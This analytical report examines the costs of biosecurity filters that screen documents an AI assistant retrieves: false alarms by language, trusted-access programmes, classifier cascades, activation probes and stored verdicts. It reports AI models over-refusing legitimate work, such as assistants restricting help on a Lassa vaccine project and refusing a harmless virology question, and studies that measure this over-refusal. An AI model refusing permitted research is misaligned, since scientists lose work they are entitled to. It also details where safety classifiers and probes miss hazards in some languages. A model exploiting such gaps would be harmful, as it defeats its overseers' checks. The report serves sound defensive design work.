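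The test needs repeating after every update. Marshall and colleagues retested four models within a few months, and three had shifted by 12 to 28 percentage points on the refuse set. New papers are useful for repeat runs because older ones may be in a guard's training data.

### Technical text in languages other than English

No published test appears to measure false alarms on scientific text by language. Marshall and colleagues state that they did not evaluate multilingual prompts, and SecureBio lists other languages among its plans. SciHazard, BioSecBench-Refusal, LatchBio's guard test and Anthropic's account of Fable 5 contain no results by language. The evidence on languages comes from everyday prompts and hate speech, not scientific text.

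Estimating the combined effect of subject and language from separate measurements is guesswork. Suppose a filter flags 0.1% of ordinary English pages, 1% of English papers near the boundary and 0.5% of ordinary Thai pages. If the effects of subject and language add up, it will flag 1.4% of Thai papers near the boundary. If they multiply, it will flag 5%. For a Thai virologist who opens 40 such papers, the chance of at least one false alarm is 43% in the first case and 87% in the second, assuming independent errors.

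The higher figure is plausible because a guard that handles Thai poorly may still detect "Salmonella" in Latin letters but miss the Thai sentence explaining that the study is about food safety. This is a conjecture, but the placeholder test would check it with little effort.

Two sets of documents would cover most of what an operator needs to measure false alarms in other languages. The first is paired abstracts, since many journals published in other languages print an English abstract beside the original. Running both versions through the filter shows the effect of language because their content is nearly the same. Abstracts contain few procedures, however, so the operator also needs methods sections, tables and theses originally written in each language.

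A sample of 300 harmless Thai papers near the boundary would be enough for a first answer, because the filter would flag about 4 of them if the effects add and about 15 if they multiply.

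## Checking which researchers bear the burden

A false positive rate counts documents, so even a separate rate for each language and subject doesn't show how many false alarms one person meets during a project. That depends on what the person reads. Suppose three researchers each open 400 documents. One of them studies Lassa fever, a viral haemorrhagic disease endemic in West Africa. The rates are invented, but they follow the pattern in the evidence on languages and subjects:

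| Researcher | Documents opened | False positive rates | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist in London | 400 ordinary English papers | 0.1% | 0.4 |
| Soil scientist in Hanoi | 200 ordinary English papers, 200 in Vietnamese | 0.1%, 0.5% | 1.2 |
| Lassa researcher in Guinea | 200 English papers near the boundary, 100 in French, 100 scanned French reports | 1%, 3%, 5% | 10 |

If 900 of every 1,000 projects resemble the cardiologist's, 90 the soil scientist's and 10 the Lassa researcher's, the filter raises 568 false alarms on 400,000 documents. Projects like the Lassa researcher's make up 1% of the total but get 18% of the false alarms. Their false alarm rate is 2.5%, while the average across all projects is 0.14%, which an operator could reasonably call a good result. A breakdown by language would also hide this difference, because half of the Lassa researcher's documents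 are in English and the French rate mostly reflects people who read French pages about other things.

Some blocked documents are also harder to replace than others. If the filter withholds one English trial of a blood pressure drug, a review article probably reports the same result. A scanned ministry report on an outbreak in one district may be the only record of its case numbers. The loss that matters is therefore closer to

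unreplaced losses = documents opened × false positive rate × chance that no other source has the information

If that chance is 10% for the cardiologist and 50% for the Lassa researcher, the cardiologist loses 0.04 sources per project and the Lassa researcher loses 5. The Lassa researcher meets 25 times as many false alarms but loses 125 times as much information. An operator can estimate that chance by taking harmless documents that were flagged in real sessions, having the model search again without them, and asking a specialist what is missing from the answer.

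### Science outside English

A good deal of science is available only in languages other than English. For *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science*, Amano, González-Varo and Sutherland (2016) searched Google Scholar in 16 languages for documents on biodiversity conservation from a single year. They found 75,513, of which 35.6% were not in English. About half of a sample of the non-English documents had no English title or abstract, so a false alarm test built from paired abstracts would miss them. Conservation depends heavily on local fieldwork, so the non-English share may well be lower in virology, but outbreak reports and regional disease surveys are probably closer to conservation research than to molecular biology in this respect.

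Even when an English substitute exists, some readers need more time to read it. Amano and colleagues (2023), in *The Manifold Costs of Being a Non-Native English Speaker in Science*, surveyed 908 environmental scientists from eight countries. Early-career researchers from countries with low English proficiency reported taking nearly twice as long as native speakers to read an English paper.

The survey's questions about reading and writing did not account for AI tools, and an assistant that summarises English papers in Vietnamese or French could remove much of this burden. But that also makes the assistant more useful to these scientists than to native English speakers, so they lose more when a filter interrupts it.

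### Safety Cost in six languages

The most direct evidence that safety measures burden some language groups more than others comes from model alignment, the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared aligned and unaligned versions of four open models: Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B. The study did not test filters or involve retrieved documents.

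They made the unaligned versions with a technique that finds the direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusing and removes it from the weights, leaving most other abilities intact. Both versions then answered harmless questions that sound harmful, taken from the over-refusal test sets XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. The researchers used 100 prompts per set in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, with GPT-4o as the translator. GPT-5-mini judged which answer in each pair was more helpful.

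The Safety Cost of a language is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the unaligned model's answer, not the percentage of usefulness lost. Two equally helpful models would each win half of the comparisons if there were no ties, so a Safety Cost of 50% can mean no loss. The differences between languages are more informative than the levels. With 300 prompts per language, a gap of less than about 8 percentage points could be chance.

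Yoon and colleagues also measured how much alignment protects users in each language. They subtracted the aligned model's rate of unsafe answers from the unaligned model's, using a separate set of harmful prompts. If alignment cuts unsafe answers from 60% to 20%, this "Safety Gain" is 40 percentage points.

In most of the non-English cases, alignment reduced unsafe answers by less than in English and still made harmless answers less useful. The researchers call this a double penalty. It is surprising because a safety mechanism that rarely engages should rarely get in the way, but it can happen if a model reacts to the wrong features of a text, missing harmful requests and holding back on harmless ones. The guard model HaloGuard made both kinds of error in Hindi and Thai. Chinese speakers got about the same protection as English speakers, but most of the models also had a higher Safety Cost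 in Chinese than in English.

Outright refusals explain only part of the loss. On OR-Bench-Hard, whose prompts lie closest to the safety boundary, the Safety Cost closely followed the refusal rate. On the other two test sets, the aligned and unaligned models refused about equally often. The judge still preferred the unaligned answers more often outside English, usually because they gave more usable detail or covered more of the question. Users would hardly notice this loss because they never see the fuller answer.

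#### The exceptions

Qwen3 showed the opposite pattern, with English speakers facing the highest Safety Cost. The Safety Cost was lower in other languages mainly because the model's safety training often did not take effect in them, so their speakers also got more harmful answers.

Thai on Llama-3.3 is the other exception, because it had slightly more protection than English. Thai is the only non-English language in the test that Llama-3.3 officially supports, and Yoon and colleagues take the result as a sign that targeted alignment reduces the Safety Cost. The evidence for that is thin, because the Safety Cost was still slightly higher for Thai than for English.

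A further experiment avoided the editing of weights. The researchers trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from the same base, identical except that one received 20,000 English safety examples and the other 20,000 ordinary instructions. (They left out Korean because these models produced garbled Korean.)

| Language | Safety Cost, newly trained pair | Safety Cost, released Qwen3-32B |
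|---|---|---|
| English | 57.9% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | 41.5% | 55.6% |
| Vietnamese | 43.8% | 47.0% |
| Arabic | 41.4% | 44.1% |
| Thai | 39.5% | 45.0% |

English ranks highest under both methods, which supports the measuring technique. But this is the Qwen3 pattern, the reverse of the main finding, and safety examples written only in English would be expected to have the most effect in English. The claim that speakers of other languages usually bear more of the burden still rests on the edited versions of three models. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese checked about 100 comparisons each. When neither they nor the judge called a tie, they agreed on the winner 88% to 93% of the time.

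#### The same comparison for a filter

An operator could adapt this design to a retrieval hazard filter more easily than Yoon and colleagues could apply it to a model, because a filter can be turned off. The operator would give the same system the same research question twice, once with the filter and once without, and a judge who doesn't know which is which would compare the answers. This would detect answers that read well but have less substance because a source never reached the model, which a count of flagged documents can't do.

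The questions should come from researchers who work in each language. For most questions the filter flags nothing, so any difference between the two answers is random. It therefore makes sense to compare only sessions where the filter flags at least one harmless document, and to multiply the loss by how often such sessions occur in each language.

### Leaving a language unscreened

Leaving Thai unscreened would spare Thai speakers every false alarm, but as with Qwen3, the protection would be weak. If a chat model's safety training fails in Thai, the Thai speaker who gets the dangerous advice is the person most likely to be harmed.

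A weapons-related filter spreads the risk differently, because leaving one language unscreened weakens everyone's protection. An English speaker can ask in English and have the model read a Thai protocol that the filter missed, and the weapon's victims need not speak Thai. Thai speakers may still be somewhat more exposed, because someone who reads Thai can check the model's translation against the original and probably lives among other Thai speakers. Thai speakers also stand to lose most from a hurried correction, since an operator with no working Thai filter might block all Thai documents after an incident.

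Fairness to Thai speakers is therefore a reason to build a filter with acceptable error rates in Thai, but a poor reason to switch on one that misses most hazards and flags many harmless papers, because that filter would subject Thai speakers to the double penalty.

### A Lassa vaccine project in Nigeria

After a recent resurgence of Lassa fever, Nigeria's federal government called on researchers to develop vaccines. One scientist, whose laboratory works with bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), has described trying to answer that call using three AI assistants. The scientist planned to use reverse vaccinology, which starts from a pathogen's genome and predicts which fragments of its proteins, called epitopes, will provoke an immune response. They wanted to know how the genetic diversity of the strains circulating in Nigeria should guide the choice of viral sequences.

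ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited their help. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, addressed the question and then helped design the epitopes. The laboratory is now ready to display them on a phage and test the result as a vaccine.

This is one person's report, and it doesn't include the prompts or the model versions, so the reason for the restrictions is unknown. Nothing in it suggests that language played a part. A scientist in Boston asking the same thing might well have met the same restrictions, because the topic was the design of vaccine components from a dangerous virus. Location matters mainly because it affects who needs to do this research. Lassa fever is endemic in Nigeria and rare in Boston, so a rule that treats every Lassa question alike mostly burdens West African laboratories.

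The scientist supports biological safeguards but asks whether these ones reduced any risk or just sent a user to another provider. For this user, they only caused a switch and some lost time. A malicious user could have switched just as easily. The restriction may still have some value because the other model may be less capable, but easy switching lowers the benefit that an operator should weigh against the burden. A filter on retrieved documents is even easier to get around, because anyone with the link can open the page.

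### Who can get trusted access

The usual answer to such cases is trusted access for vetted users. Anthropic's version for biology is the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes it as a way for life scientists to use Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1, with safeguards designed for professional research. The model's other safeguards stay in place.

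Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and at first admitted only a set of US organisations. It said it was coordinating with the government to add domestic and international partners. US policy therefore partly determines whether organisations abroad are admitted. When the government lifted export controls on the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic likewise restored access for US organisations. Wider access has a precedent, since Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* also records that the company extended Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity partnership, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

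With Mythos 5.2, the current version, life sciences researchers can apply to the programme, and access goes to "vetted organizations". Neither announcement gives the vetting criteria, the eligible countries or the languages in which someone can apply, so a laboratory in Guinea can't tell whether applying is worth the effort.

OpenAI publishes more of its rules. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to have a verifiable identity, an affiliation with an organisation and the authority to apply on its behalf. The research must fit the institution's mission. The approved purposes include vaccine development and public health work, so the Lassa project's subject would qualify. The terms don't list eligible countries or specify a language for applications.

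The harder conditions concern the institution. The form has questions about channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider misuse, and a named person who oversees access. The organisation must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. It must also cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone breaks the terms, unless it is a government body legally barred from doing so. A large university has lawyers and a compliance office to handle this, but a small laboratory's director may have to sign personally for risks that nobody there can assess.

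Two other OpenAI programmes are narrower. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for "select institutions" with existing service agreements, which apply through their account representative. In its description of the programme, OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. OpenAI also limits a research preview of GPT-Rosalind, its most capable life sciences model, to eligible institutions, according to the model's *Request access* page.

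In the OpenAI user forum thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a virologist in Taiwan complains that the model refused to say whether the acidity inside cells changes during an enterovirus infection. The virologist writes that the university has no institutional account and no budget for one, so researchers pay for their own accounts. Another user worries about scientists in Brazil, who already have less access to computing and laboratory supplies. But a doctoral student in the United States, whose department pays for a personal account, can't apply for trusted access as an individual either. So institutional backing seems to matter at least as much as country.

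A user in another thread, *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, had the impression that the programme was open only in the US, or at least hard for individuals to enter. OpenAI's terms don't restrict it to the US. They also let applicants without an OpenAI organisation ID enter "N/A", so the Taiwanese university's lack of an account need not prevent the virologist from applying, though someone with authority would still have to sign. People who got access without trouble have little reason to post, so these threads can't show how common the problem is.

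### Vetting through institutions

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) make the fullest case for relying on institutions. They write about biological design tools, which generate proteins or genomes, and take banking rules as their model. A bank verifies who a customer is and then watches for patterns that don't fit, rather than trying to infer the customer's honesty from each payment.

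Under the proposal, a researcher applies through a home institution, which confirms the person's identity, role and intended use. The developer keeps a list of trusted institutions, screens outputs and watches for behaviour that doesn't match the declared purpose. For example, a reviewer would let a scientist who had declared work on influenza vaccines continue generating sequences that resemble viral proteins, but would look more closely if the scientist had declared an interest in mitochondrial genomes.

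The argument for having institutions vouch for their researchers is strong for a retrieval filter. A university knows whether its employee runs a virology laboratory, while the developer sees only text. The university also already has biosafety and ethics committees. An institution that vouches carelessly can lose access, so it has a reason to check.

The suggested signs of a trustworthy institution favour those already inside the system. They include a biosafety committee, federally funded research, a record of compliance and an existing relationship with the developer. Requiring federal funding favours American institutions unless the developer accepts equivalents from other governments. An existing relationship mainly shows that the institution has been the developer's customer or partner.

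Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor outsiders such as visiting scholars and independent researchers. This would help someone with a collaborator at a recognised university. But an institution's standing suffers if the outsider it sponsors misuses the tool, so it has good reason to turn strangers away. They would treat a refusal to sponsor as a further sign of risk, though it may only mean that nobody at the university knows the applicant.

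Their plan for developers to share exclusion lists has a similar weakness. It would stop a banned user from moving to another provider, as the Nigerian scientist did for an honest reason, but it would also spread one developer's mistake to all the others. Feldman and colleagues require human review before a suspension, which reduces that risk, provided the reviewer can read the researcher's documents.

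#### Verifying individuals

The forum users propose that OpenAI verify people directly. The virologist suggests checking a person's institutional web page, identity card and email address. The doctoral student suggests a yearly check of transcripts, grant numbers and publications, with a questionnaire and a background check. The student admits that even this scheme would be easiest for Americans. An automatic search for publications could also miss scientists who publish mainly in Portuguese or Vietnamese journals.

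Individual checks are easier to forge, and a developer has nobody else to hold responsible when one fails. Credentials also don't show what a person intends. The users whom Anthropic blocked in September 2026 over possible weapons work were scientists. Asking for less proof where the risk is lower might be a workable compromise. Feldman and colleagues already want requirements to rise with a tool's risk, and reading a published diagnostic study through an assistant is far less risky than designing a genome. An institutional email address and a record of work in the field could be enough for reading such a study.

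### What trusted access leaves unchanged

A classifier that mistakenly reacts to Thai script or a badly parsed table may keep doing so under looser rules for vetted users. An operator who blocks unreadable scans by default must also decide whether vetted users may receive them. People outside biology, such as a schoolteacher whose lesson material triggers the filter, have no professional reason to apply for vetting.

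Trusted access can also widen the gap between researchers while reducing the total burden. Suppose virologists at large American universities and at small laboratories elsewhere all encounter 10 false alarms per project. At the universities, 90% are eligible, half of those apply, and the programme approves 90% of the applications, so 41% get access. At the small laboratories, the figures are 40%, 30% and 60%, so only 7% get access. If access removes every false alarm, the average falls from 10 to 6.0 at the universities and to 9.3 at the small laboratories.

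These figures are invented, but an operator can collect the real ones. It already holds the applications, and could record each applicant's country, type of institution, language, waiting time and outcome. Comparing applicants with the users whose sessions produce the most flags would show who never applies. Application records alone would miss researchers who read the conditions and gave up.

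## Lowering the cost before accepting it

Trusted access helps only the people who get it, but an operator can also make the filter cheaper to run and its false alarms less harmful for everyone. Most of these measures reduce recall somewhat, and several work worst in the languages an extension is meant to add.

### Cascades

A retrieval filter can use the same kind of cascade as the training-data filter that O'Brien and colleagues built. The cost per document is

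expected cost = cost of first check + escalated share × cost of second check

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a cascade in which the first check cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The formula gives 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, or 43% of the cost of running the second check on everything. The first check accounts for 77% of that, matching the share Anthropic reports. In practice, the whole system was 5.4 times cheaper than its predecessor, but a newer model and better software had already made the second check 3 times cheaper. The cascade itself therefore reduced the cost by a factor of 1.8, less than the 2.3 the formula predicts.

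Checking every text with a small model and escalating some to a larger one stops saving time once the escalated share reaches 1 − (time for first check ÷ time for second check). In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) describe a cascade close to that point. They paired one of their smallest classifiers, which has about 0.15 billion parameters and labels text without generating any, with YuFeng-XGuard, a guard with 8 billion parameters. They escalated every text on which the small model's confidence fell below a set level. The test set, PolyGuard, covers 17 languages. The last column below applies the formula to the two models' single-request times of 20 and 51 milliseconds.

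| Setup | Prompts escalated | F1, prompts | Responses escalated | F1, responses | Expected time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER Guard alone | – | 66.2 | – | 49.1 | 20 ms |
| Cascade, 95% confidence | 43% | 77.4 | 35% | 65.0 | 42 ms |
| Cascade, 99% confidence | 62% | 81.1 | 58% | 70.2 | 52 ms |
| YuFeng-XGuard alone | – | 85.8 | – | 79.2 | 51 ms |

At the stricter setting, the cascade takes as long as the large guard alone and is less accurate, but it still requires less computation. Because the small model has under 2% of the large one's parameters, the cascade needs roughly 64% of the large guard's arithmetic when it escalates 62% of cases, and 45% when it escalates 43%. The cascade would therefore help an operator short of GPUs more than one trying to shorten the wait.

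The cascade should escalate far less of real retrieval traffic than of PolyGuard, because PolyGuard contains many harmful and borderline texts, while most web pages are plainly harmless. But it may be less accurate on retrieved documents, because they resemble responses more than prompts, and the cascade's largest loss is on responses, at 9 to 14 points of F1.

The small model's confidence is also a poor guide to which texts need a second check. *SafeRoute* (2025) compared several confidence-based rules with a model trained to recognise texts that a small guard model gets wrong and a large one gets right. The trained router identified these texts better than the confidence-based rules on all but one test set. But training it requires examples of the small guard's mistakes, which the operator would have to collect for a new language.

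#### When the first check reads a language badly

A hazardous document has to get through both stages to be caught, so

cascade recall = share of hazardous documents escalated × second check's recall on them

Suppose the first check escalates only 40% of hazardous Thai documents, and the second check catches 90% of those. The cascade then catches 36% of all hazardous Thai documents. The operator would see low costs and few false alarms in Thai, and might mistake both for signs that the filter works well.

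The opposite failure, sending too many pages to the second check, is safer but expensive. If unfamiliar script causes the first check to send on about 90% of Thai pages, the cost in the Anthropic example rises to 0.33 + 0.90 = 1.23, or 23% more than sending every Thai page straight to the second check.

The obvious remedy is to send pages in languages that the first check reads poorly straight to the second check. If these make up 5% of pages, the average cost rises from 0.43 to 0.46. To help find these languages, the operator can log the share of pages escalated in each language at no extra cost. A language whose share differs greatly from the English share is worth testing, though the difference may only reflect what people read in that language.

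A check that is fast on short text can also be slow on long documents. Minko and colleagues trained GLiNER Guard on at most 384 tokens at a time, so the 12-page English paper from the earlier estimate would need at least 41 pieces. At 20 milliseconds each, checking them one after another would take about 0.8 seconds, twice as long as the three checks with a 4-billion-parameter guard. Processing many pieces at once would cut this to about 0.2 seconds at the model's best measured throughput.

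A longer input window avoids much of the problem. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) describes small classifiers that accept 4,096 tokens, so they can cover the same paper in four pieces. The multilingual versions were trained on translations into 23 languages. The training labels also include harmless but sensitive categories, such as general medical information, which should help with scientific text. There are no published results for either family of models on weapons-related papers.

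### Two generations of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers are the best-documented case of a developer reducing both computing costs and refusals of harmless queries. The first generation added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. According to Anthropic, the next generation adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, an 87% drop.

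The drop in refusals is less certain than it looks. The 0.38-point rise comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, where it amounts to 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic's 2025 announcement says that it wasn't statistically significant. The 0.05% comes from a month of traffic on which the new system ran without acting on its verdicts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also has a more even comparison, in which a version of the old design flagged only 0.073%:

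| System | Computing cost, old design = 100 | Production traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Old design: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Internal probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

On these figures, the new design refused about a third less often than the old one. The final step, which replaced the cascade's first check with a probe of the model's internal activity, cut computation by a factor of eight but flagged about 40% more traffic than the cascade. Anthropic evidently judged this tradeoff worthwhile, and it probably was at such low rates.

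The 1% figure applies to traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, although the test ran on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same classifier adds a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model, so an operator should budget for it in dollars per million tokens. Anthropic translated some of its synthetic training examples into other languages, but none of these results is broken down by language or reported separately for retrieved pages.

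### Reading the model's internal activity

The probe takes so little compute because it uses internal values that the main model computes anyway. At each token, it multiplies these values by learned weights and adds up the results to get a harmfulness score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that this takes about 377,000 operations per token for a model with 27 billion parameters. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

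Google DeepMind had similar results in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), where a probe that passed only uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. A research session full of papers is a very long input, which the researchers say is difficult for probes, and they designed a new type of probe to handle long inputs.

A probe could save even more on scanned documents, because a probe on a model that reads page images needs no parser. *OMNIGUARD* (2025) reports that one such classifier detected harmful prompts in text, images and audio, including in low-resource languages (those with little text available for training models). The tests used standard safety benchmarks, so whether the classifier would work on a dense page of laboratory methods is unknown.

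A probe is most useful as a second layer that catches some of what the retrieval filter missed, particularly in formats the filter can't parse. It can't replace screening beforehand, because it has nothing to measure until the model has read the document. By then the operator has paid to process the document, and its contents can influence everything the model writes next. The operator can stop the answer, remove the document and restart from an earlier point, but an agent may already have sent a search query based on what it read.

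*OMNIGUARD*'s method could also run on a separate, smaller open model before the main model receives any input. This would be an ordinary retrieval filter, and the operator would pay to run that model on every document.

Probes may also raise more false alarms on scientific requests. Anthropic found that its probe flagged harmless ones more often than its separate classifiers did. In the final system, a flag from the probe only triggers a closer check, but the probe's score still makes up 55% of that check's verdict. Biologists would therefore likely see a false alarm rate above the 0.05% average.

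### Whether a probe works in every language

Two recent papers reach different conclusions about whether a model that understands Swahili represents harm in Swahili much as it does in English. If it does, a probe trained on English would also cover Swahili with no extra work.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones such as Khmer and Yoruba. But a harmfulness score derived from the models' activity in ten high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the others. Scores were lower in those languages, so a threshold suited to English was too high. Resetting the threshold for each language often improved accuracy, even with only one or two examples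 each of harmful and harmless requests.

The researchers also used the recalibrated score to steer the models towards or away from refusing. With 32 examples of each kind per language, refusals of harmful requests in low-resource languages rose to 67.2%, with an added delay of 0.7% to 2.2%. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 9.8% to 12.7% on average, but the increase was much larger for the Qwen model in Sinhala, from 11.6% to 25.6%.

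Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that the harmless requests in this kind of test are too easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. If the two share no vocabulary, a probe can succeed by reacting to surface features. Balani and Panda trained probes on English only and tested them in nine other languages, first with unrelated harmless requests and then with harmless requests from XSTest that sound harmful.

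The scores below are for Qwen2.5-7B and measure separation as in the hate speech test, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column is a rough conversion into recall, assuming that both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Language | Unrelated harmless requests | Harmless requests that sound harmful | Implied recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 94% |
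| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 87% |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 41% |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 12% |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 11% |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 2% |

The harder comparison is the relevant one for a hazard filter because papers on vaccines and diagnostics share much of their vocabulary with hazardous protocols. Even the drop from 0.997 to 0.931 more than halves recall at a fixed false positive rate. The scores for Amharic are not usable at any threshold.

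The evidence has weaknesses. A small translation model produced all the non-English requests, and a harmful request can differ from its harmless counterpart by one word. Balani and Panda found that Telugu scored far worse than Vietnamese even though the translations were about equally good, so bad translation probably doesn't explain the whole drop. With only nine languages, they couldn't separate the effect of scarce training data from that of splitting words into many tokens.

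The models in both papers may barely understand the languages where probes did worst. On a general knowledge test with four options per question, where guessing scores 25%, the three models Aziz and colleagues tested scored between 23% and 34.5% in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba. Balani and Panda's results with their second model, Aya Expanse, are consistent with this. Its developers built it for 23 languages including Hindi, and the harder Hindi score with this model was 0.980. Telugu, Swahili and Amharic aren't among the 23, and their scores were all 0.804 or below.

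A probe may therefore work about as well in a language as the model itself does. That would be reassuring, since a model can do little with a protocol it can't process. But neither paper tests a model that performs well in Swahili or Amharic, as the strongest current models probably do. The danger would be a language that the model handles well but in which the probe's separation is still poor. An operator with access to the model's internals can check for such languages by running the harder comparison in every language where the model scores well on ordinary questions.

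### Labels without written reasons

Guards that write out their reasoning were by far the slowest in the earlier timings. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) presents ResponseGuard, which reads a text, with or without an image, and returns only a probability of harm. ResponseGuard took 68 milliseconds per verdict, while a guard that first wrote about 238 tokens of reasoning took about 10 seconds, roughly 150 times as long.

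The faster guard was slightly better at classifying model answers (F1 of 77.3 versus 76.6) and worse at classifying user requests (75.9 versus 78.7). A retrieved document is more like an answer than a request, because the harmful information is in the text itself and classifying it doesn't require inferring someone's purpose. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two guards also have different underlying models.

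A probability also lets the operator of a retrieval filter raise the threshold until false alarms are rare. The reasoning guard left almost nothing to adjust, because 99.8% of its scores were practically zero or one. When Na limited false alarms to 1%, that guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, and a retrieval filter needs a much lower rate than that.

ResponseGuard tends to flag images too readily. Its average precision fell from 81.7% on text to 67.7% on images, while its recall fell only from 87.1% to 81.9%. Some of the drop in precision may come from the share of harmful items in each test. An operator who planned to skip parsing and send page images to such a guard should expect extra false alarms, although the test images weren't scanned papers.

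When the guard could decline the half of cases it was least confident about, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%, which makes it a reasonable first check in a cascade. The operator gives up the explanation, which a reviewer who doesn't read Thai well would miss most, but a slower guard can write one afterwards for the few documents that someone disputes.

### Training on a few representative languages

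Labelled examples in every language are another large expense. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, tried to avoid most of it by training a guard with about half a billion parameters on only 13 languages. To choose them, they translated a set of harmful prompts into 100 languages, ran the translations through a multilingual model and sorted the languages into eight groups by how similarly the model represented them. They then picked one or two well-resourced languages from each group, relying on similarity to cover the rest.

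The larger version of CREST scored an average F1 of 86.3 in English and 84.7 across 11 low-resource languages it had not trained on. For Assamese and Sindhi, training on the target language instead of Hindi made little difference. In Assamese, a model trained on Hindi scored 83.9 and one trained on Assamese scored 84.7. In Sindhi, the Hindi model scored slightly higher than the Sindhi one.

These averages mostly measure whether the guard recognises harm. Three of the six tests contain only harmful requests, so they can't measure false alarms. On XSTest, CREST's F1 was 69.8. The original version of that test has 200 harmful and 250 harmless questions, and a guard that flagged all of them would score about 61.5. Machine translation produced the training data and most of the non-English tests. On one set of naturally collected cultural material, the larger model scored only 56.8.

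This method gives an operator a first filter for 100 languages using training data in only 13, but its false alarm rates on scientific text are unknown and possibly high. Adding harmless papers in the same 13 languages to the training data would be a natural improvement, in line with the earlier evidence on balanced data. The operator would still have to test all 100 languages separately.

### Storing verdicts

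Many users open the same pages, and the filter needs to read each version of a page only once. If it stores the parsed text and the score, the cost becomes

average cost = (1 − share of repeats) × cost of parsing and classifying

The store saves more on English papers than on papers in less widely read languages, where the operator needs the saving more. Suppose 60% of the English papers in a session are already in the store but only 10% of the Thai ones are, because few people open any given Thai thesis. At the lower parsing price used earlier, the cost of a session of 40 scanned English papers falls from USD 0.74 to USD 0.30, while the cost of a Thai session with a token premium of 2 falls only from USD 0.76 to USD 0.68.

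An operator that runs its own search index can screen documents as it adds them, so users never wait for the filter. However, the operator then also has to screen documents that nobody opens.

A stored verdict can become outdated and let hazards through, because someone can replace a harmless page with a hazardous one at the same address or serve different content to different visitors. The operator should therefore attach the verdict to a fingerprint of the file's exact contents, computed after each download, rather than to the address. Any update to the filter should also mark old verdicts for rechecking, or hazards that the old version missed will keep passing. Storing scores instead of yes-or-no labels at least lets the operator change a threshold without reading everything again.

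Stored verdicts work poorly with a guard that also reads the user's request, because each verdict applies only to that request. A stored false alarm also affects every later reader of the page until someone corrects it.

### Screening in parallel with other work

In the earlier session, the filter added about 8 seconds to each of eight rounds, 6 for parsing and 2 for classifying five papers. If the guard classifies each paper as soon as its pages are ready, only the last paper's 0.4 seconds of classification remain after parsing. This cuts the total wait from 64 to about 51 seconds without reducing safety.

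A main model that reads page images can also start before the filter has finished. If it spends 5 seconds of each round reading and planning, the filter delays it by only 1.4 seconds a round, or 11 seconds in all. The operator holds back the model's output until the filter finishes, and discards it if the filter flags a document. Since flags are rare, this wastes little computing.

But the model then reads hazardous documents before the verdict, so safety depends on holding back all its output until the verdict arrives. That includes search queries, code and messages to other agents as well as the visible answer. For an agent with many tools, missing one of these channels would defeat the filter, so it is better to wait for the verdict before the model reads the documents, unless the delay is intolerable.

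### Making each false alarm less costly

Some false alarms will remain after all of this, and the operator can still limit how much each one costs the reader.

**Setting a separate threshold for each language** corrects shifted scores like those that Aziz and colleagues found, but it can't help where the scores of hazardous and harmless documents overlap. If the Thai filter separates the two poorly, raising its threshold until Thai readers get no more false alarms than English readers will let many more hazardous Thai documents through. The operator has to choose between equal false positive rates and equal recall, and should record which it chose. A few dozen examples are enough to find a shift, but confirming a false positive rate of 0.5% takes far more.

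**Redacting a passage.** If a filter removes one of a paper's three pieces because of a false alarm, the reader loses four pages. A filter that could locate the suspect paragraph of 300 tokens would remove only 2% of the text. However, the filter would then have to catch every hazardous passage separately. Suppose a dangerous procedure is spread over two pieces and the filter catches each with a probability of 90%, independently. Dropping the whole paper after any flag fails only when the filter misses both pieces, which happens 1% of the time. Redaction leaves at least one of them in place 19% of the time. A compromise is to redact when a single score is just above the threshold and drop the document when a score is very high or several pieces are flagged.

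**Fallback to a weaker model** keeps the user working, but it protects less against dangerous documents than against dangerous questions. A weaker model may not know the answer to a dangerous question, but it can read the answer if the document contains it. O'Brien and colleagues found that even small models did well once the relevant abstract was in context. Fallback therefore makes sense for borderline papers, while documents that score very high should stay out of both models' context.

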